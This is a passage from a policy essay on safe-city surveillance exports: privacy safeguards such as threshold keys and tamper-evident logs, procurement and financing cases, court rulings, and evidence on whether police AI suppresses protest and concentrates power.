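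Requiring all five holders to agree is safer at every level of pressure, but it gets in the way of legitimate police work, and police who have just lost track of a bomber in a crowd will not accept it for long. If each holder is reachable at short notice 90% of the time, at least three of the five will be available in 99% of emergencies, but all five will be available in only 59%.

Assuming that the holders act independently also understates the risk. If there is a one-in-five chance of a crisis in which the government can make all five yield at once, perhaps by decree, the risk at *p* = 0.3 rises from 16% to 33%. A government can also try repeatedly. If it tried ten times, with an independent 16% chance each time, it would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. That figure is too high because holders who refused once would probably refuse again, but the 16% for a single attempt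 understates the danger over several years.

A case in Uganda shows how pressure on one person can affect others. In June 2026 soldiers seized Erias Lukwago, a former mayor of Kampala and the lawyer of the imprisoned opposition politician Kizza Besigye, at his home. According to allAfrica's *Is Uganda Returning to its 'Dark Days'?* (2026), this happened on the morning he was due to serve a court summons on the chief of the defence forces, who is the president's son. If five people, including a lawyer, had each held a share of a surveillance key, all five would have noticed.

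The choice of key holders matters more than the cryptography. A judge, a data protection commissioner, an ombudsman, a bar association and an opposition nominee would be a sensible group in principle, but if the president appoints three of them, the president effectively controls the key. Holders abroad would be harder to intimidate, but a government could fairly object that foreigners were deciding whom its police may look for.

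### Warrants, logs and sealed hardware

Cryptographers have proposed accountable warrants, mainly with wiretaps in mind, to reconcile secret investigations with public oversight. Applied to a watchlist, the idea works as follows. A judge signs an order to add a face, and the matching server rejects any face without a valid signature. On the same day the judge publishes a fingerprint of the order,

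*c* = *H*(order, *r*)

where *H* is a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that nobody can feasibly reverse, and *r* is a random number that stops outsiders from guessing the order and checking the guess. The suspect learns nothing from *c*. When the investigation ends, the court releases the order and *r*, and anyone can confirm that the text matches the fingerprint and that nobody wrote it afterwards.

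The public can count the orders even while their contents are secret, so a rise from 40 a month to 4,000 would be visible immediately. Related designs for abuse-resistant access make decryption impossible unless the public record already contains an entry for it, so the police can't open a file first and record it later. These protections still depend on the judge, because the software will accept an order covering everyone who attended a rally if a compliant court signs it.

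Tamper-evident logs deal with the past. Each new entry *e*ᵢ goes into a fingerprint together with the fingerprint before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

If someone deletes last year's entry from the log, every later fingerprint changes. Someone outside the police must hold a recent fingerprint, or the operator could recalculate the whole chain undetected. Such a log would have helped in Nairobi, where a traffic officer reportedly traced cars for an auctioneer. He could have typed in a false reason for each search, but he could not have erased the searches undetected, and an auditor could have compared them with the police's case files. A log offers much less protection against a minister who orders a search and also decides who reads the log.

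It also records only what passes through the system, so the police could copy the footage to another machine and search it there. Remote attestation, in which hardware proves which software it is running, is an attempt to close that gap. A chip in the camera or server contains a secret signing key from its manufacturer. When the device starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of the software. An inspector sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprint, which shows that the answer is new. The inspector then compares the fingerprint with that of a published program that deletes every face not on the watchlist.

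This would let an outsider test a promise like the one Hong Kong's police made to limit how long they keep data. But the proof covers only the software. It doesn't show where the camera points, who is on the watchlist, or whether a second cable carries the video elsewhere. The inspector must also trust the chip's manufacturer, which in most buying countries would be foreign. And the operator keeps the device in its own building. Researchers with physical access to protected chips have repeatedly broken them, and a state has more time and money than they do.

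### The second camera

Most weaknesses in these tools concern who can switch them off, who controls the watchlist, and whether they can be bypassed with another camera.

| Tool | Who can switch it off | Does it limit who goes on the watchlist? | Does a second camera defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted matching | The operator, by installing ordinary software | No, and it may hide abuse | Yes |
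| Threshold key | The operator, for new footage; for old footage, only enough holders | If additions need the holders' consent | Yes |
| Accountable warrants | The operator, by replacing the server | Yes, as far as the judges are independent | Yes |
| Tamper-evident log | The operator, though the gap shows | No, but it can record every change | Yes |
| Hardware proof | The operator, though the proofs then stop | No | Yes |

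The last column is less damning than it looks, because the cost of a second set of cameras depends on what the police want to learn. An officer with a phone and ordinary recognition software can identify people at one rally, and no safeguard on the city's network will stop him. To trace a particular woman's movements over the past six months, the police would need cameras all over the city and records covering that whole period. A second network like that is expensive and hard to hide. These tools therefore offer little protection to a known activist whom the police already follow, and more to the much larger number of people the police aren't yet interested in.

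A government can order new cameras to record without encryption at any time, but it can't decrypt footage that is already encrypted without the people who hold shares of the key. If three of the five holders destroy their shares, no one can decrypt that footage.

### Why imperfect limits may still be worth having

These tools largely fail in countries like Uganda, where people need them most. Police there confirmed using the cameras against alleged protesters, but this evidence of abuse did not stop state surveillance, which was still expanding significantly five years later, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Uganda* (2026).

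Many countries that buy surveillance systems fall between secure democracy and settled autocracy. Their courts sometimes rule against the government, their newspapers print some of what they find, and their rulers worry about the next election. In these countries, an obstacle that a determined ruler could remove may still prevent some abuse, because most abuse comes from less determined people, such as an officer doing a favour or a minister who wants something quickly but would drop the idea if it meant asking a judge.

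Requiring approval for each search also hinders mass identification more than ordinary investigations. Suppose each of three key holders spends ten minutes on a request. A murder inquiry that needs five searches would take them a combined two and a half hours. Identifying 5,000 people at a rally one by one would take 2,500 hours, so the government would have to ask for blanket approval, and a key holder might leak that request. A flat daily limit on searches would have a similar effect and, once in place, would not depend on anyone's courage, though the operator could still try to raise it.

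How long a safeguard delays an abusive government depends on whether the safeguard is in software or hardware. Hong Kong's police switched on facial recognition across an existing network on a single day. In Mauritius, contractors were still installing cameras three years after the police had signed for them. A government that wanted to identify faces but had inherited sensors too coarse to show them would need a hardware project like the one in Mauritius. That would require a budget and a contract, and an election might take place before the work was finished.

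The best argument for privacy-preserving design doesn't depend on the operator's good behaviour. A later government can't seize data that nobody collected. It can dismiss the judges, arrest the key holders and install new software to watch whomever it likes from then on, but it can't find out who attended a meeting the year before, who visited whom, or which lawyer's car stood outside which house. The people most at risk after a coup or a rigged election are often those who acted openly while it was still safe, and being more careful afterwards can't undo what they did.

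A city cannot look for fugitives everywhere without collecting faces. It could restrict recognition to a few places where wanted people are likely to pass, such as railway stations and border crossings, check faces there against signed watchlist entries, and immediately delete the data of everyone else. On ordinary streets, it could use sensors that cannot capture a face. It would catch fewer fugitives than São Paulo does. A later government that wanted to trace people's movements would inherit counts from the streets and, from the stations and crossings, a list of people whom a judge had already ordered the police to find.

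## Have privacy-protecting alternatives won contracts, and why?

None of the best-documented safe city contracts, such as those in Kenya, Mauritius and Ecuador, went to a bidder that offered to keep data from the police. This is limited evidence against privacy-preserving design, because Kenya and Mauritius gave rival suppliers little or no chance to bid. Nobody has published a list of safe city tenders with every offer, so it is also impossible to tell how often governments have turned down a more private system.

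Sales in related markets give some idea of what wins contracts. Governments have adopted an identity platform whose developers advertise privacy. In Ethiopia, an American-backed consortium and a Chinese-backed one bid for phone licences, and only the American-backed one won. Korean and Japanese firms sell urban technology abroad with funding from their own governments.

### An identity platform with 14 national rollouts

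MOSIP, the Modular Open Source Identity Platform, is free software for building a national identity system. The International Institute of Information Technology in Bangalore launched it in 2018, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding MOSIP* (2026). India's identity programme, Aadhaar, had shown what such a system could do, but its architecture was too customised for other countries to copy. A government that adopts MOSIP takes the core code and buys everything else, such as fingerprint scanners and matching software, from any supplier whose product fits the published interfaces.

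Counts of adopters need the same care as counts of safe cities, because a country that signs a memorandum of understanding may only run a pilot. In February 2026, 29 countries had signed memoranda with MOSIP, six of them in Latin America, according to Biometric Update's *MOSIP Connect 2026 targets sustainability, practical use cases for digital ID* (2026). By May, MOSIP was reporting more than 185 million identities across 14 national rollouts, according to Biometric Update, so about half of the signatories had reached a national rollout.

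MOSIP's pilot is free and carries no obligation. Over three or four months, MOSIP trains the government's engineers and registers two or three thousand people, using sample devices and software licences from its commercial partners. It usually discards the data afterwards. Most countries that have completed a pilot have moved towards a national rollout. Chinese surveillance firms use the same sales technique, offering free trials that draw governments into their range of products (Weber, 2025, *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*).

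Philanthropies led by the Gates Foundation, including Omidyar Network and Tata Trusts, paid for MOSIP's core software, and Norway's aid agency also contributed. MOSIP runs on an estimated $5–7 million a year, less than half the $16.6 million a year that Mauritius pays to lease its cameras and command centre. Developing an open platform costs much less than installing one, and other lenders pay for the installation. The World Bank is funding Ethiopia's identity programme with $350 million, at least 50 times MOSIP's annual core budget. In Nigeria, the European Investment Bank and the French development agency are lending alongside the World Bank.

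Biometric Update presents freedom from lock-in as MOSIP's main attraction. Participants at a 2018 conference of African identity agencies had identified dependence on a single supplier as a major barrier, especially for poorer countries. MOSIP lets a government change suppliers without being tied to one firm's biometric templates, the layer that makes a safe city system hard to replace. Accounts of MOSIP describe privacy as a quality of the design, but there is little sign that it decided any of the sales.

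The model still depends on donors. The Gates Foundation has grants worth over $28 million running until 2028 and 2029, but it plans to scale back some of its financial inclusion work by 2030. MOSIP hopes that universities, governments and its roughly 100 commercial partners will take over more of the work.

### What MOSIP protects, and from whom

MOSIP's designers built in data minimisation, consent procedures and encryption. The better grade of approved fingerprint or iris scanner encrypts data as it is captured, while with the lower grade the data is not encrypted until it reaches a server. A digital wallet lets people carry their own credentials and show them to anyone who needs to check them. No biometric data except facial images leaves the system, according to the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Modular Open Source Identity Platform*, an entry in a register of open technology.

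That exception matters most for a camera network. Police cannot use fingerprints to identify someone walking past a camera, but with a national collection of facial images they could identify almost anyone their cameras recorded, including people who are not on a watchlist. MOSIP does not connect its registers to street cameras. Each government runs its own register, so its laws determine whether it may do so.

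MOSIP has also assessed its own safeguards against 43 recommendations for technology providers in a United Nations framework and found that it met more than 30, according to Biometric Update's *MOSIP says fully aligned with UNDP's DPI safeguards initiative*. "Fully aligned" is generous for a preliminary score that may be as low as 72%, and the assessment covers the platform but not how each government uses it.

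Morocco was the first country to sign up, and its interior ministry has enrolled more than 23 million people in a MOSIP population register. An official told Biometric Update that the number each person receives is used only for social programmes, not for banking or phone contracts, which limits the linking of records. However, a household that wants benefits must also join a second register, which scores its standard of living using data from the tax authority and from water, electricity and phone suppliers. Means-testing may need that data, but the ministry operating the system also oversees the national security directorate, and it hopes to pilot facial recognition to check beneficiaries' identities.

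In Uganda, another of Biometric Update's case studies, police have confirmed using facial recognition cameras to find alleged protesters. A government can therefore adopt a platform that advertises privacy and still track its opponents by other means. MOSIP has easily won contracts but has hardly limited state power.

Identity systems also give governments a reason to care about privacy that cameras do not. Enrolment in Morocco's population register is voluntary, so officials have to persuade people to come to a centre and give their fingerprints. Police can film people without enrolling them or earning their trust, which removes one of the few commercial arguments for protecting privacy.

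### Ethiopia's phone licence

Supporters of Western finance might most like to cite Ethiopia's 2021 auction, in which the government was opening its state phone monopoly to competition and hoped to award two new licences. Twelve groups expressed interest, but only two bid, according to TeleGeography's *All Change in Ethiopia*. A consortium led by Kenya's Safaricom offered $850 million and won a licence. The government rejected a $600 million bid from South Africa's MTN as too low.

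Rival powers backed the two bids. The US government's International Development Finance Corporation was ready to lend to Safaricom's consortium, while MTN's group included China's Silk Road Fund. *Vodafone et al win Ethiopia licence, but it's not over yet* relays the Wall Street Journal's suggestion that the auction was a commercial proxy war. According to Nyabiage's *China's Ethiopian ambitions suffer setback with telecoms decision*, Ethiopia rejected that idea and said it was open for business to everyone.

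Price is the better explanation. TelecomTV's *Vodafone consortium lands license in Ethiopia, but MTN misses out* reports that the prime minister credited the winner's fee, the highest on offer, and "a very solid investment case". Two licences were available, so MTN missed out because it failed to meet the government's price, not because the American-backed bid beat it. The American loan was to be up to $500 million, so it could have covered the $250 million gap between the bids only if half of it were effectively a gift. A subsidy that large would be about as generous as a 2% Chinese loan to a government that would otherwise pay 10%, and it would be unusual for a loan to a group of large companies.

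The consortium seems never to have received the loan. Mwanaspoti's *US delays Sh54bn loan for Safaricom Ethiopia entry* reports that the DFC held it back later in 2021 because of the war in Tigray. The EastAfrican's *IFC injects $257m in Safaricom Ethiopia* (2023) reports that the two sides had stopped talking by June 2023 because another lender had stepped in. The new lender, the World Bank's International Finance Corporation, which finances private business, put in $157.4 million of equity and a $100 million loan. Another World Bank agency guaranteed the shareholders' investments up to $1 billion.

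The American money could not be spent on Chinese equipment. The consortium still signed a contract with Huawei in November 2021, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. Capacity's *Safaricom picks Huawei and Nokia for Ethiopia network* (2022) reported that Nokia built the core of the network and covered the capital, while Huawei covered the rest of the country. Even a completed loan might have changed little, since the condition applied only to the DFC's own money and the shareholders had put in $1.24 billion by 2023. One shareholder, with about a tenth of the shares, was the state-owned development investor of Britain, which had ordered its own phone companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks.

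An American-backed bid won, but Chinese equipment still went into most of the country. The backers wanted to exclude Chinese suppliers, not to protect callers' privacy, and they failed. The auction is more encouraging for an outside bidder, because Ethiopia invited bids and compared them on a known criterion. Mauritius did not do this when it bought its cameras.

### Korean loans and Japanese principles

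South Korea competes directly with China for safe city contracts and, like China, offers cheap state loans to pay for them. In August 2024 Hyundai AutoEver, the carmaker's software subsidiary, signed an 89 billion won ($66 million) contract for public safety infrastructure in and around Luanda, the capital of Angola (Shin, 2024, *Hyundai AutoEver wins $66 mn public safety contract in Angola*). A year earlier it had won a similar contract in Mozambique for 105.4 billion won (about $79 million). The loans for both came from a South Korean state fund managed by the Export-Import Bank of Korea.

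These deals reflect a deliberate policy. In 2022 the Korean police and the bank agreed to look for loan projects that would establish a "Korean-style policing system" abroad, according to Cho's *Police Agency and Export-Import Bank Sign MOU to Promote International Development Cooperation*. Korea also pays for demonstrations. In 2025 its K-City Network programme offered 300–400 million won each for up to six trials of Korean smart city technology in foreign cities. All six would cost at most 2.4 billion won, less than 3% of the Angolan contract, so a trial is a cheap way to reach a buyer before it writes its specifications.

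Korean firms can win contracts when a loan comes with the product, but the product is not necessarily private. Shin's account of the two African contracts mentions no privacy feature. Hanwha Vision, another Korean company, supplied about 2,000 AI cameras to a district of Lima in 2025, and Lokmat Times' *2,000 AI CCTVs deployed in Peru's Lima district for public safety* (2025) calls the project one of the company's largest foreign deployments of advanced surveillance technology.

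Japan includes privacy in the material promoting its smart city systems. The Japanese government decided in 2021 to export these systems and its ideas about managing their data, particularly to the rest of Asia, according to *The "Smart City" Debate* (2025). Its guidebook for cities recommends a "resident-centric" approach that starts from what people need instead of what companies want to sell. The guidebook also adopts five principles, one of which is privacy and transparency, from an alliance of cities that grew out of the 2019 G20 summit in Osaka.

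Japan offers funding alongside its smart city principles. Its infrastructure ministry lists about 200 billion yen of lending and 50 billion yen of equity for smart city and related projects in South-East Asia. It also pays Japanese firms to study projects in 26 cities there. Crime prevention is among the eligible services, but the studies need not involve policing. In 2025 the programme accepted a proposal from NEC (2025) and an engineering firm to calculate the value of disaster prevention in a new town near Jakarta. NEC also sells facial recognition cameras, including in Saudi Arabia, so Japan's smart city principles evidently do not govern everything its companies export.

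| Case | Price | Finance | Openness | Law | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSIP | Free code and pilot | Donors, then development banks | Main attraction | Each country sets its own rules | In the design, rarely the reason for adoption |
| Ethiopian licence | Decisive | American loan, apparently never drawn | Open auction | The state had to end its monopoly | No visible role |
| Korean safety systems | Not comparable without rival bids | Cheap state loans, probably decisive | No visible role | No visible role | Not advertised |
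| Japanese smart cities | Not comparable without rival bids | State loans and equity | A stated principle | Voluntary guidebook | A stated principle |

The cases fit the finance explanation best, though MOSIP shows that design can matter too. Its design attracted governments because it protected them, leaving them free to change suppliers. A company selling privacy-protecting cameras would probably do better to emphasize that freedom first, before the rights of the people filmed.

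### Slow money with conditions

An American development finance agency studies whether a project is feasible, then requires competitive bids and checks that the buyer has followed the rules before letting it choose a contractor. In Kenya, the Export-Import Bank of China could combine credit, equipment, planning and installation in a single agreement. *No One Waits for Washington*, an opinion article in Georgetown Security Studies Review, blames the step-by-step American process, more than a lack of money, for America's failure to displace Huawei in Kenya and Ethiopia, where ministers had budgets to spend and elections to face.

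Critics are right that American financing is slow, but the usual remedy, copying the Chinese package, would hurt a privacy-preserving bidder. The competitive stage that slows American financing also gives a small firm with an unusual product a chance to enter. A package like China's would favor whichever large American company had proposed the project, as the Chinese one favored Huawei in Mauritius.

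According to the same article, statutes also forbid American agencies to finance systems for domestic monitoring or political control, which rules out much of what a safe city system does. A privacy-preserving network that counts crowds and detects falls, with sensors too coarse to show a face, might qualify for financing where a facial recognition network would not. Much would depend on how the agencies' lawyers defined monitoring, and no loan decision has yet settled the question.

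Little American funding has been available for AI exports of any kind. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment described American export support as rigid, short of resources and spread over too many agencies. The US Export-Import Bank has a programme to help firms compete with China in ten sectors, but 88% of its support between 2020 and 2023 went to renewable energy and wireless communications. AI shared the remaining 12% with seven other sectors. The bank also generally requires at least 51% of a project's value to come from the United States, which is hard to achieve with equipment whose parts come from several countries. Chinese sellers are cheaper and also flexible about payment. Weber notes that Ecuador obtained surveillance equipment in exchange for oil.

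The article recommends that Washington concentrate on cloud services and AI models in a handful of countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, and ask in return for cooperation on export controls, secure data centres and the removal of Chinese hardware from sensitive networks. This would not produce privacy-protecting cameras, and the deal leaves out the residents whom those governments' cameras film. The article lists greater visibility into AI development abroad and the ability to cut off adversaries among the benefits to the United States. These are ordinary aims for a great power, but a government that has read them may wonder why American infrastructure would leave it more independent than Chinese infrastructure does.

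President Trump's order of July 2025, which set up an American AI Exports Program, has a similar emphasis. It offers federal support to groups of companies that sell chips, models and applications as one package. The package must include security and cybersecurity measures, which protect a system against outsiders but don't restrict how its operator uses it. The order's examples of applications include education, health care and transport, so a city might use the programme for traffic counting, but the order was not written with police cameras in mind.

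The European Union launched its own programme, Global Gateway, in December 2021, with a target of up to €300 billion in investment by 2027. That sum covers energy, transport, health and education as well as digital projects, and it includes private money that the EU hopes to attract, so it doesn't indicate how much a supplier of privacy-protecting cameras could borrow. The European Investment Bank's part in Nigeria's identity programme is a better guide. It shows that European lenders will finance large state data systems if they serve a development purpose the lenders can defend at home.

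A lender could make privacy a condition of its loan. It might withhold the first payment until the government publishes an impact assessment, or fund only sensors that cannot capture a face. The lender has most influence before it pays out, so requiring certain equipment at the start is much more effective than getting a promise about how the police will behave ten years later. But borrowers can find other funding, as happened in Ethiopia. The DFC was arguably doing what such conditions are for when it held back its loan over the war in Tigray, yet the consortium found other money and kept its Chinese supplier. A condition works only if the borrower wants the loan more than it dislikes the condition, or if other lenders impose the same one.

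### Blueprints, standards and sanctions

Besides lending, outside governments can change how they present AI governance. Thibaut, who cites Estonia's public digital systems as a model for her open-source blueprints, advises democracies to talk about development more than "safety" or "democratic values". She argues that governments in poorer countries are unlikely to see AI governance as their concern unless someone connects it to their existing plans. A seller of privacy-protecting cameras who followed this advice would first promise faster patrols and lower network bills, and mention later that the system cannot recognise faces.

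MOSIP's method could be applied to city surveillance as well as identity. A team with a similar budget could maintain open command-centre software, publish the interfaces that cameras must support, and pay laboratories to check that each approved camera blurs faces or discards video before it sends anything. MOSIP already does something like this for biometric devices. Suppliers first test their own products against its rules, and those that want a higher grade go to an independent laboratory. The first such laboratory, in Australia, issued its first certificates in 2024. Privacy-protecting cameras still lack a customer, though. MOSIP had social ministries and the World Bank, but safe city systems are usually bought by police forces, which would have to want a product that limits what they can do.

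Technical standards could put some of that restraint into the specifications that ministries copy. Brookings' *Geopolitical implications of AI and digital surveillance adoption*, a 2022 policy brief, found that only Chinese companies were proposing facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency whose standards many countries adopt quickly. It urged the United States and its allies to draft alternatives and to subsidise companies that take part. A standard could, for instance, require systems to delete the template of anyone who does not match an entry on the watchlist. A buyer could still change the setting afterwards, but the system would at least delete by default, and an auditor could check it against the standard.

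The same brief called for the US National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's DARPA to fund privacy-preserving computer vision, and Weber was still calling for support for privacy-preserving technology in 2025. More research would help, particularly on false alarms at night and in crowds. But blurring people lowers the better detectors' accuracy by less than a point, so laboratory science is no longer the main obstacle. A trial on a real police network would probably increase sales more than further improvement in tests on recorded video, and South Korea offered only about $220,000–300,000 for each of its trials.

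Brookings' first recommendation was that democracies show they can use facial recognition and similar tools responsibly at home. Their record so far is mixed. A foreign police chief could point out that British police scan faces in crowds, that San Diego's streetlight cameras ended up filming protesters, and that Dallas is buying cameras with a recognition function it promises not to use.

Sanctions target Chinese suppliers rather than supporting their competitors. In 2019 the American government restricted sales of American components to Hikvision, Dahua and several Chinese facial recognition firms, and the Treasury has since limited American investment in Huawei and some surveillance companies. American firms are important makers of the underlying hardware, so the component controls might be expected to hurt these suppliers, but Brookings could not tell how well they were working because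 the supply chains are too opaque. According to the Georgetown article, sanctions and diplomatic pressure changed officials' rhetoric in Kenya and Ethiopia but did not change their purchases.

Even a successful sanction might do nothing for privacy. A city that can no longer get a Hikvision camera can buy one with the same capabilities from Hanwha or NEC. The restrictions depend on who made the camera rather than on what it does with people's faces, which matters more for their privacy. To help a privacy-preserving supplier, a government would have to restrict the function, for example by controlling exports of city-wide face search from any country, including its own.

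### When a court writes the specification

Domestic pressure has sometimes achieved more than foreign offers. In Kenya, members of the Nubian minority, who had long struggled to get identity papers, were among those who sued over Huduma Namba, a national biometric identity system for which the French company Idemia had supplied the registration kits. In January 2020 the High Court allowed the system to go ahead only under a proper legal framework and forbade the government to collect people's DNA or GPS coordinates. In October 2021 it found the rollout of the new identity cards unlawful because the government had not first carried out the impact assessment required by Kenya's 2019 data protection act.

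The ban on collecting DNA is the most durable kind of privacy protection, and it applied to any supplier. But the second ruling came after the state had registered tens of millions of people, and in 2023 the government introduced a successor scheme under another name. Judges can remove parts of a system or delay it, but they are less able to stop a determined ministry from trying again.

The Buenos Aires case is closer to that of a safe city system, because a court there stopped live facial recognition itself. The city had introduced it in 2019 to find fugitives. A judge suspended it in April 2022, after an inquiry indicated that officials had requested biometric data on millions of people, although the national list of fugitives had only about 40,000 names. In September another judge ruled that the city had introduced the system unconstitutionally, because the oversight required by the city's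 own law was not in place. The system had led to arrests, but it stayed off because of the missing oversight.

Such rulings can change what a buyer wants. A police chief whose cameras a judge has ordered turned off has paid for equipment he cannot use, and next time he might value a system that would survive an impact assessment. Privacy would protect his investment, much as avoiding vendor lock-in does for a ministry that adopts MOSIP. A supplier could sell privacy restrictions to him as protection against lawsuits.

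A privacy act is not enough for this, since Mauritius and Uganda have one too. Kenya and Argentina also had people willing to sue and judges willing to rule against the government. Donors who want to create demand for privacy-protecting systems might therefore achieve more by funding litigation and the staff of data protection offices than by subsidising cameras, although a government can turn away a foreign-funded lawyer more easily than a camera.

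Both courts acted after the government had bought its system and paid the supplier. Requiring an impact assessment before the tender would give a privacy-preserving firm a better chance, because the police would have to state what they needed the data for while they could still choose a different design. South Africa issued its tender for police body cameras before it had any law on facial recognition, so a bidder that left recognition out would fail to meet the specification.

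## What follows for the long-run concentration of power?

People who worry about the long-run concentration of power fear that the effects of many local surveillance purchases, such as one city's camera network, add up. In their account, surveillance makes opponents easier to find, which lets a ruler repress them more precisely. People then protest less, rulers stay in office longer, and eventually few free countries remain as examples or refuges. Each step needs its own evidence, because a government can find its opponents easily and still fall.

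### Watching without watchers

The need for labour used to limit what a secret police force could do. Weber points out that East German officers had to listen to their recordings themselves, and that the country had one secret police officer for every 166 inhabitants, or one agent for every 6.5 counting informers and part-time spies. At one officer per 166 inhabitants, a country of 50 million would need about 300,000 full-time officers.

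Cameras alone don't remove this limit. Nairobi's 2,000 cameras record 48,000 hours of video a day. An officer who followed sixteen screens through an eight-hour shift would cover 128 of those hours, so watching all the video would take 375 officers. Facial recognition helps the police find people whose pictures they already have. It is less useful when they have only a description, or don't yet know who they are looking for.

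AI models that connect pictures with language are closing that gap. Hikvision sells a search tool called AcuSeek, in which the user types a description, such as a person in a red jacket, and receives the matching clips within seconds. Hikvision (2025) announced in September that it had built the tool into two of its main video platforms. In its 2018 brochure, the company already promised to cut a five-hour search to five seconds, but the older software could find only what its engineers had thought to label, such as hats, bags and the colour of clothes. A typed search has no fixed list, so an officer could ask for two men handing out leaflets near a bus stop. These are the seller's descriptions rather than test results, so it is unclear how often such a search would succeed.

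Chinese police are trying to automate much more than the search. *The Party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian think tank ASPI, describes a "City Brain" in Shanghai's Pudong district that combines surveillance data from lower-level operations centres and guides the police response. Another Shanghai system compiles evidence in criminal cases for prosecutors and can recommend a sentence, so automation reduces the need for clerks as well as for people who monitor surveillance. ASPI warns that officials and vendors have reason to exaggerate what such systems can do.

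In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, Weber (2025) argues that AI can increasingly run the whole cycle of police work, from gathering information to planning, deploying units and patrolling. He expects the Communist Party to set up a national digital command centre soon. He also thinks the unpredictability of so many people will remain the Party's weak point, particularly when officials blunder and cause hardship.

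Replacing human watchers with AI saves money, but it also removes people who might refuse. Hadshar (2025) argues in *Extreme power concentration* that large undertakings have always needed large workforces, who had to be convinced that the project was good or at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. A small group with enough AI systems could do without the workers, and so would not need to convince them. In a command centre, an officer can look away, warn a cousin or talk to a newspaper. The fewer officers a system needs, the easier it is for a ruler to staff it entirely with loyal ones.

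### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that police AI reduces protest comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), by the four economists who wrote the study of surveillance deals. They collected news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. They then searched nearly three million government purchasing contracts for those that police and other security agencies had signed with any of 7,837 facial recognition firms.

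When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area usually centred on a city) rose by one standard deviation, it led the police there to buy about 0.2 standard deviations more AI in the next quarter. This makes AI's effect on unrest hard to measure. The places with the most AI tend to be those with more unrest, so a simple comparison could suggest that facial recognition causes protests.

The team got around this with the weather, which affects unrest and which the police do not choose. Thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere in China was among the most useful predictors. For each prefecture *i* and quarter *t* they fitted this equation:

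*unrest*ᵢₜ = β₁*A*ᵢₜ₋₁ + β₂*W*ᵢₜ + β₃*W*ᵢₜ*A*ᵢₜ₋₁ + controls + error

*A* is the police's stock of AI at the end of the previous quarter, and *W* is how far the weather favours unrest, both in standard deviations. β₂ was 0.92, so favourable weather strongly raised unrest where the police had an average stock of AI. β₃ was −0.23, so one standard deviation more AI cut the weather's effect by a quarter, from 0.92 to 0.69. The standard error of β₃ was 0.12, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to a half.

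AI reduced unrest more when police had also bought high-resolution cameras. The team reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in the two together halved the weather's effect on unrest, though their coefficients imply a cut of about 60%. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools had no detectable effect on it either, which counts against the idea that well-run places simply buy more technology and have fewer protests. A year after buying AI, police hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs.

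The one-quarter reduction is in the weather's effect on unrest, not in unrest as a whole. In average weather, one standard deviation more AI was associated with only about 0.15 fewer events every three months, compared with a mean of 2.4, and the difference faded once the team controlled for population. The same comparison for AI and cameras together shows more unrest. The most likely reason is again that police buy these systems after unrest, which would hide some of the benefit to them. So the study is good evidence that facial recognition dampens flare-ups in China, but it doesn't establish how much unrest there would have been without it. Beraja and colleagues say they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

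### What other governments could copy

The study has only anecdotes about importing countries. Chinese police also started with advantages that most buyers lack. One contract in the data, from Heilongjiang province, called for a facial recognition system covering at least 30 million people.

Slow installation, as in Mauritius, or poor maintenance could keep an importer from getting the same result. These problems weaken a system meant to cover a whole city, but a few dozen working cameras around a small opposition party's offices and the main square might still be enough to identify its regular supporters.

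Some sceptics think the main obstacle to copying China's control is staffing, because it depends on a well-organized body of police and informers that other states can't easily build. Weber replies that many autocracies already have one. A decade ago China had about two million uniformed police, or fewer than one for every 700 people, while Iran's Basij militia alone had roughly a million members in 2022, in a country of 89 million. Suppliers also train their customers. Meiya Pico, a Chinese firm that makes tools for extracting evidence from phones and computers, has taught police in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand.

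Weber's reply helps show that importers could use the technology, but it also supports the further objection that they may not need it. A government with a million militiamen can break up a protest without recognising anybody. Ugandan security forces killed dozens of people during the protests of November 2020, and the police also used cameras to look for alleged protesters. The cameras added to a power the government already had and was willing to use. Cameras probably matter more to a ruler who has few police or who cannot risk being seen to shoot protesters.

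Uganda is also a poor example of precise repression, because Human Rights Watch documented arbitrary arrests there in the same months. In principle, police who can identify twenty organisers have less reason to round up two thousand marchers, and a ruler who makes only twenty arrests risks less anger at home and abroad. Repression would then be more effective but look milder. This mechanism is plausible, but it has the least direct evidence of any step in the chain.

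### Other ways to lose power

Suppose that a ruler has a chance *p* each year of falling to popular protest and a chance *q* of falling in some other way, such as a coup, an election, an illness or an invasion. If those chances stay constant, the ruler can expect to last about this many more years:

*T* = 1/(*p* + *q*)

With *p* at 2% and *q* at 8%, *T* is ten years. If surveillance removed a quarter of the danger from protest, which is a generous reading of the Chinese result, *T* would rise to only 10.5 years. The gain would be larger if protest were the main danger. With *p* at 8% and *q* at 2%, the same reduction would raise *T* from 10 years to 12.5.

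Many rulers have most to fear from their own side. Street cameras do little to stop a coup by a colonel in the presidential guard, who is expected to be near the palace. Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading other forces not to intervene. Surveillance can still help, since a president could use number plate records to see which generals have been visiting one another. But the person who runs the command centre can also track the president's allies, which makes that person another potential threat.

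Rulers who expand surveillance can also lose elections. Zambia's president lost in 2021, although his government had revived the ZTE camera project, and the Mauritian government that signed the Huawei leases lost heavily in 2024. In both countries the state's cameras passed to the former opposition. Cameras evidently do not bring down a democracy by themselves. Established democracies buy a large share of China's surveillance exports, and some, like France, have had Chinese systems for years and still hold competitive elections.

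Imported surveillance AI may still do harm in a country whose courts and newspapers are already weak. In the trade study, few of the countries that bought the most during unrest later became democracies, but the numbers were too small to rule out chance. The evidence that imported surveillance keeps rulers in office longer is therefore much weaker than the evidence that surveillance reduces unrest in China.

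### Caplan's 5% and Clare's 0.3%

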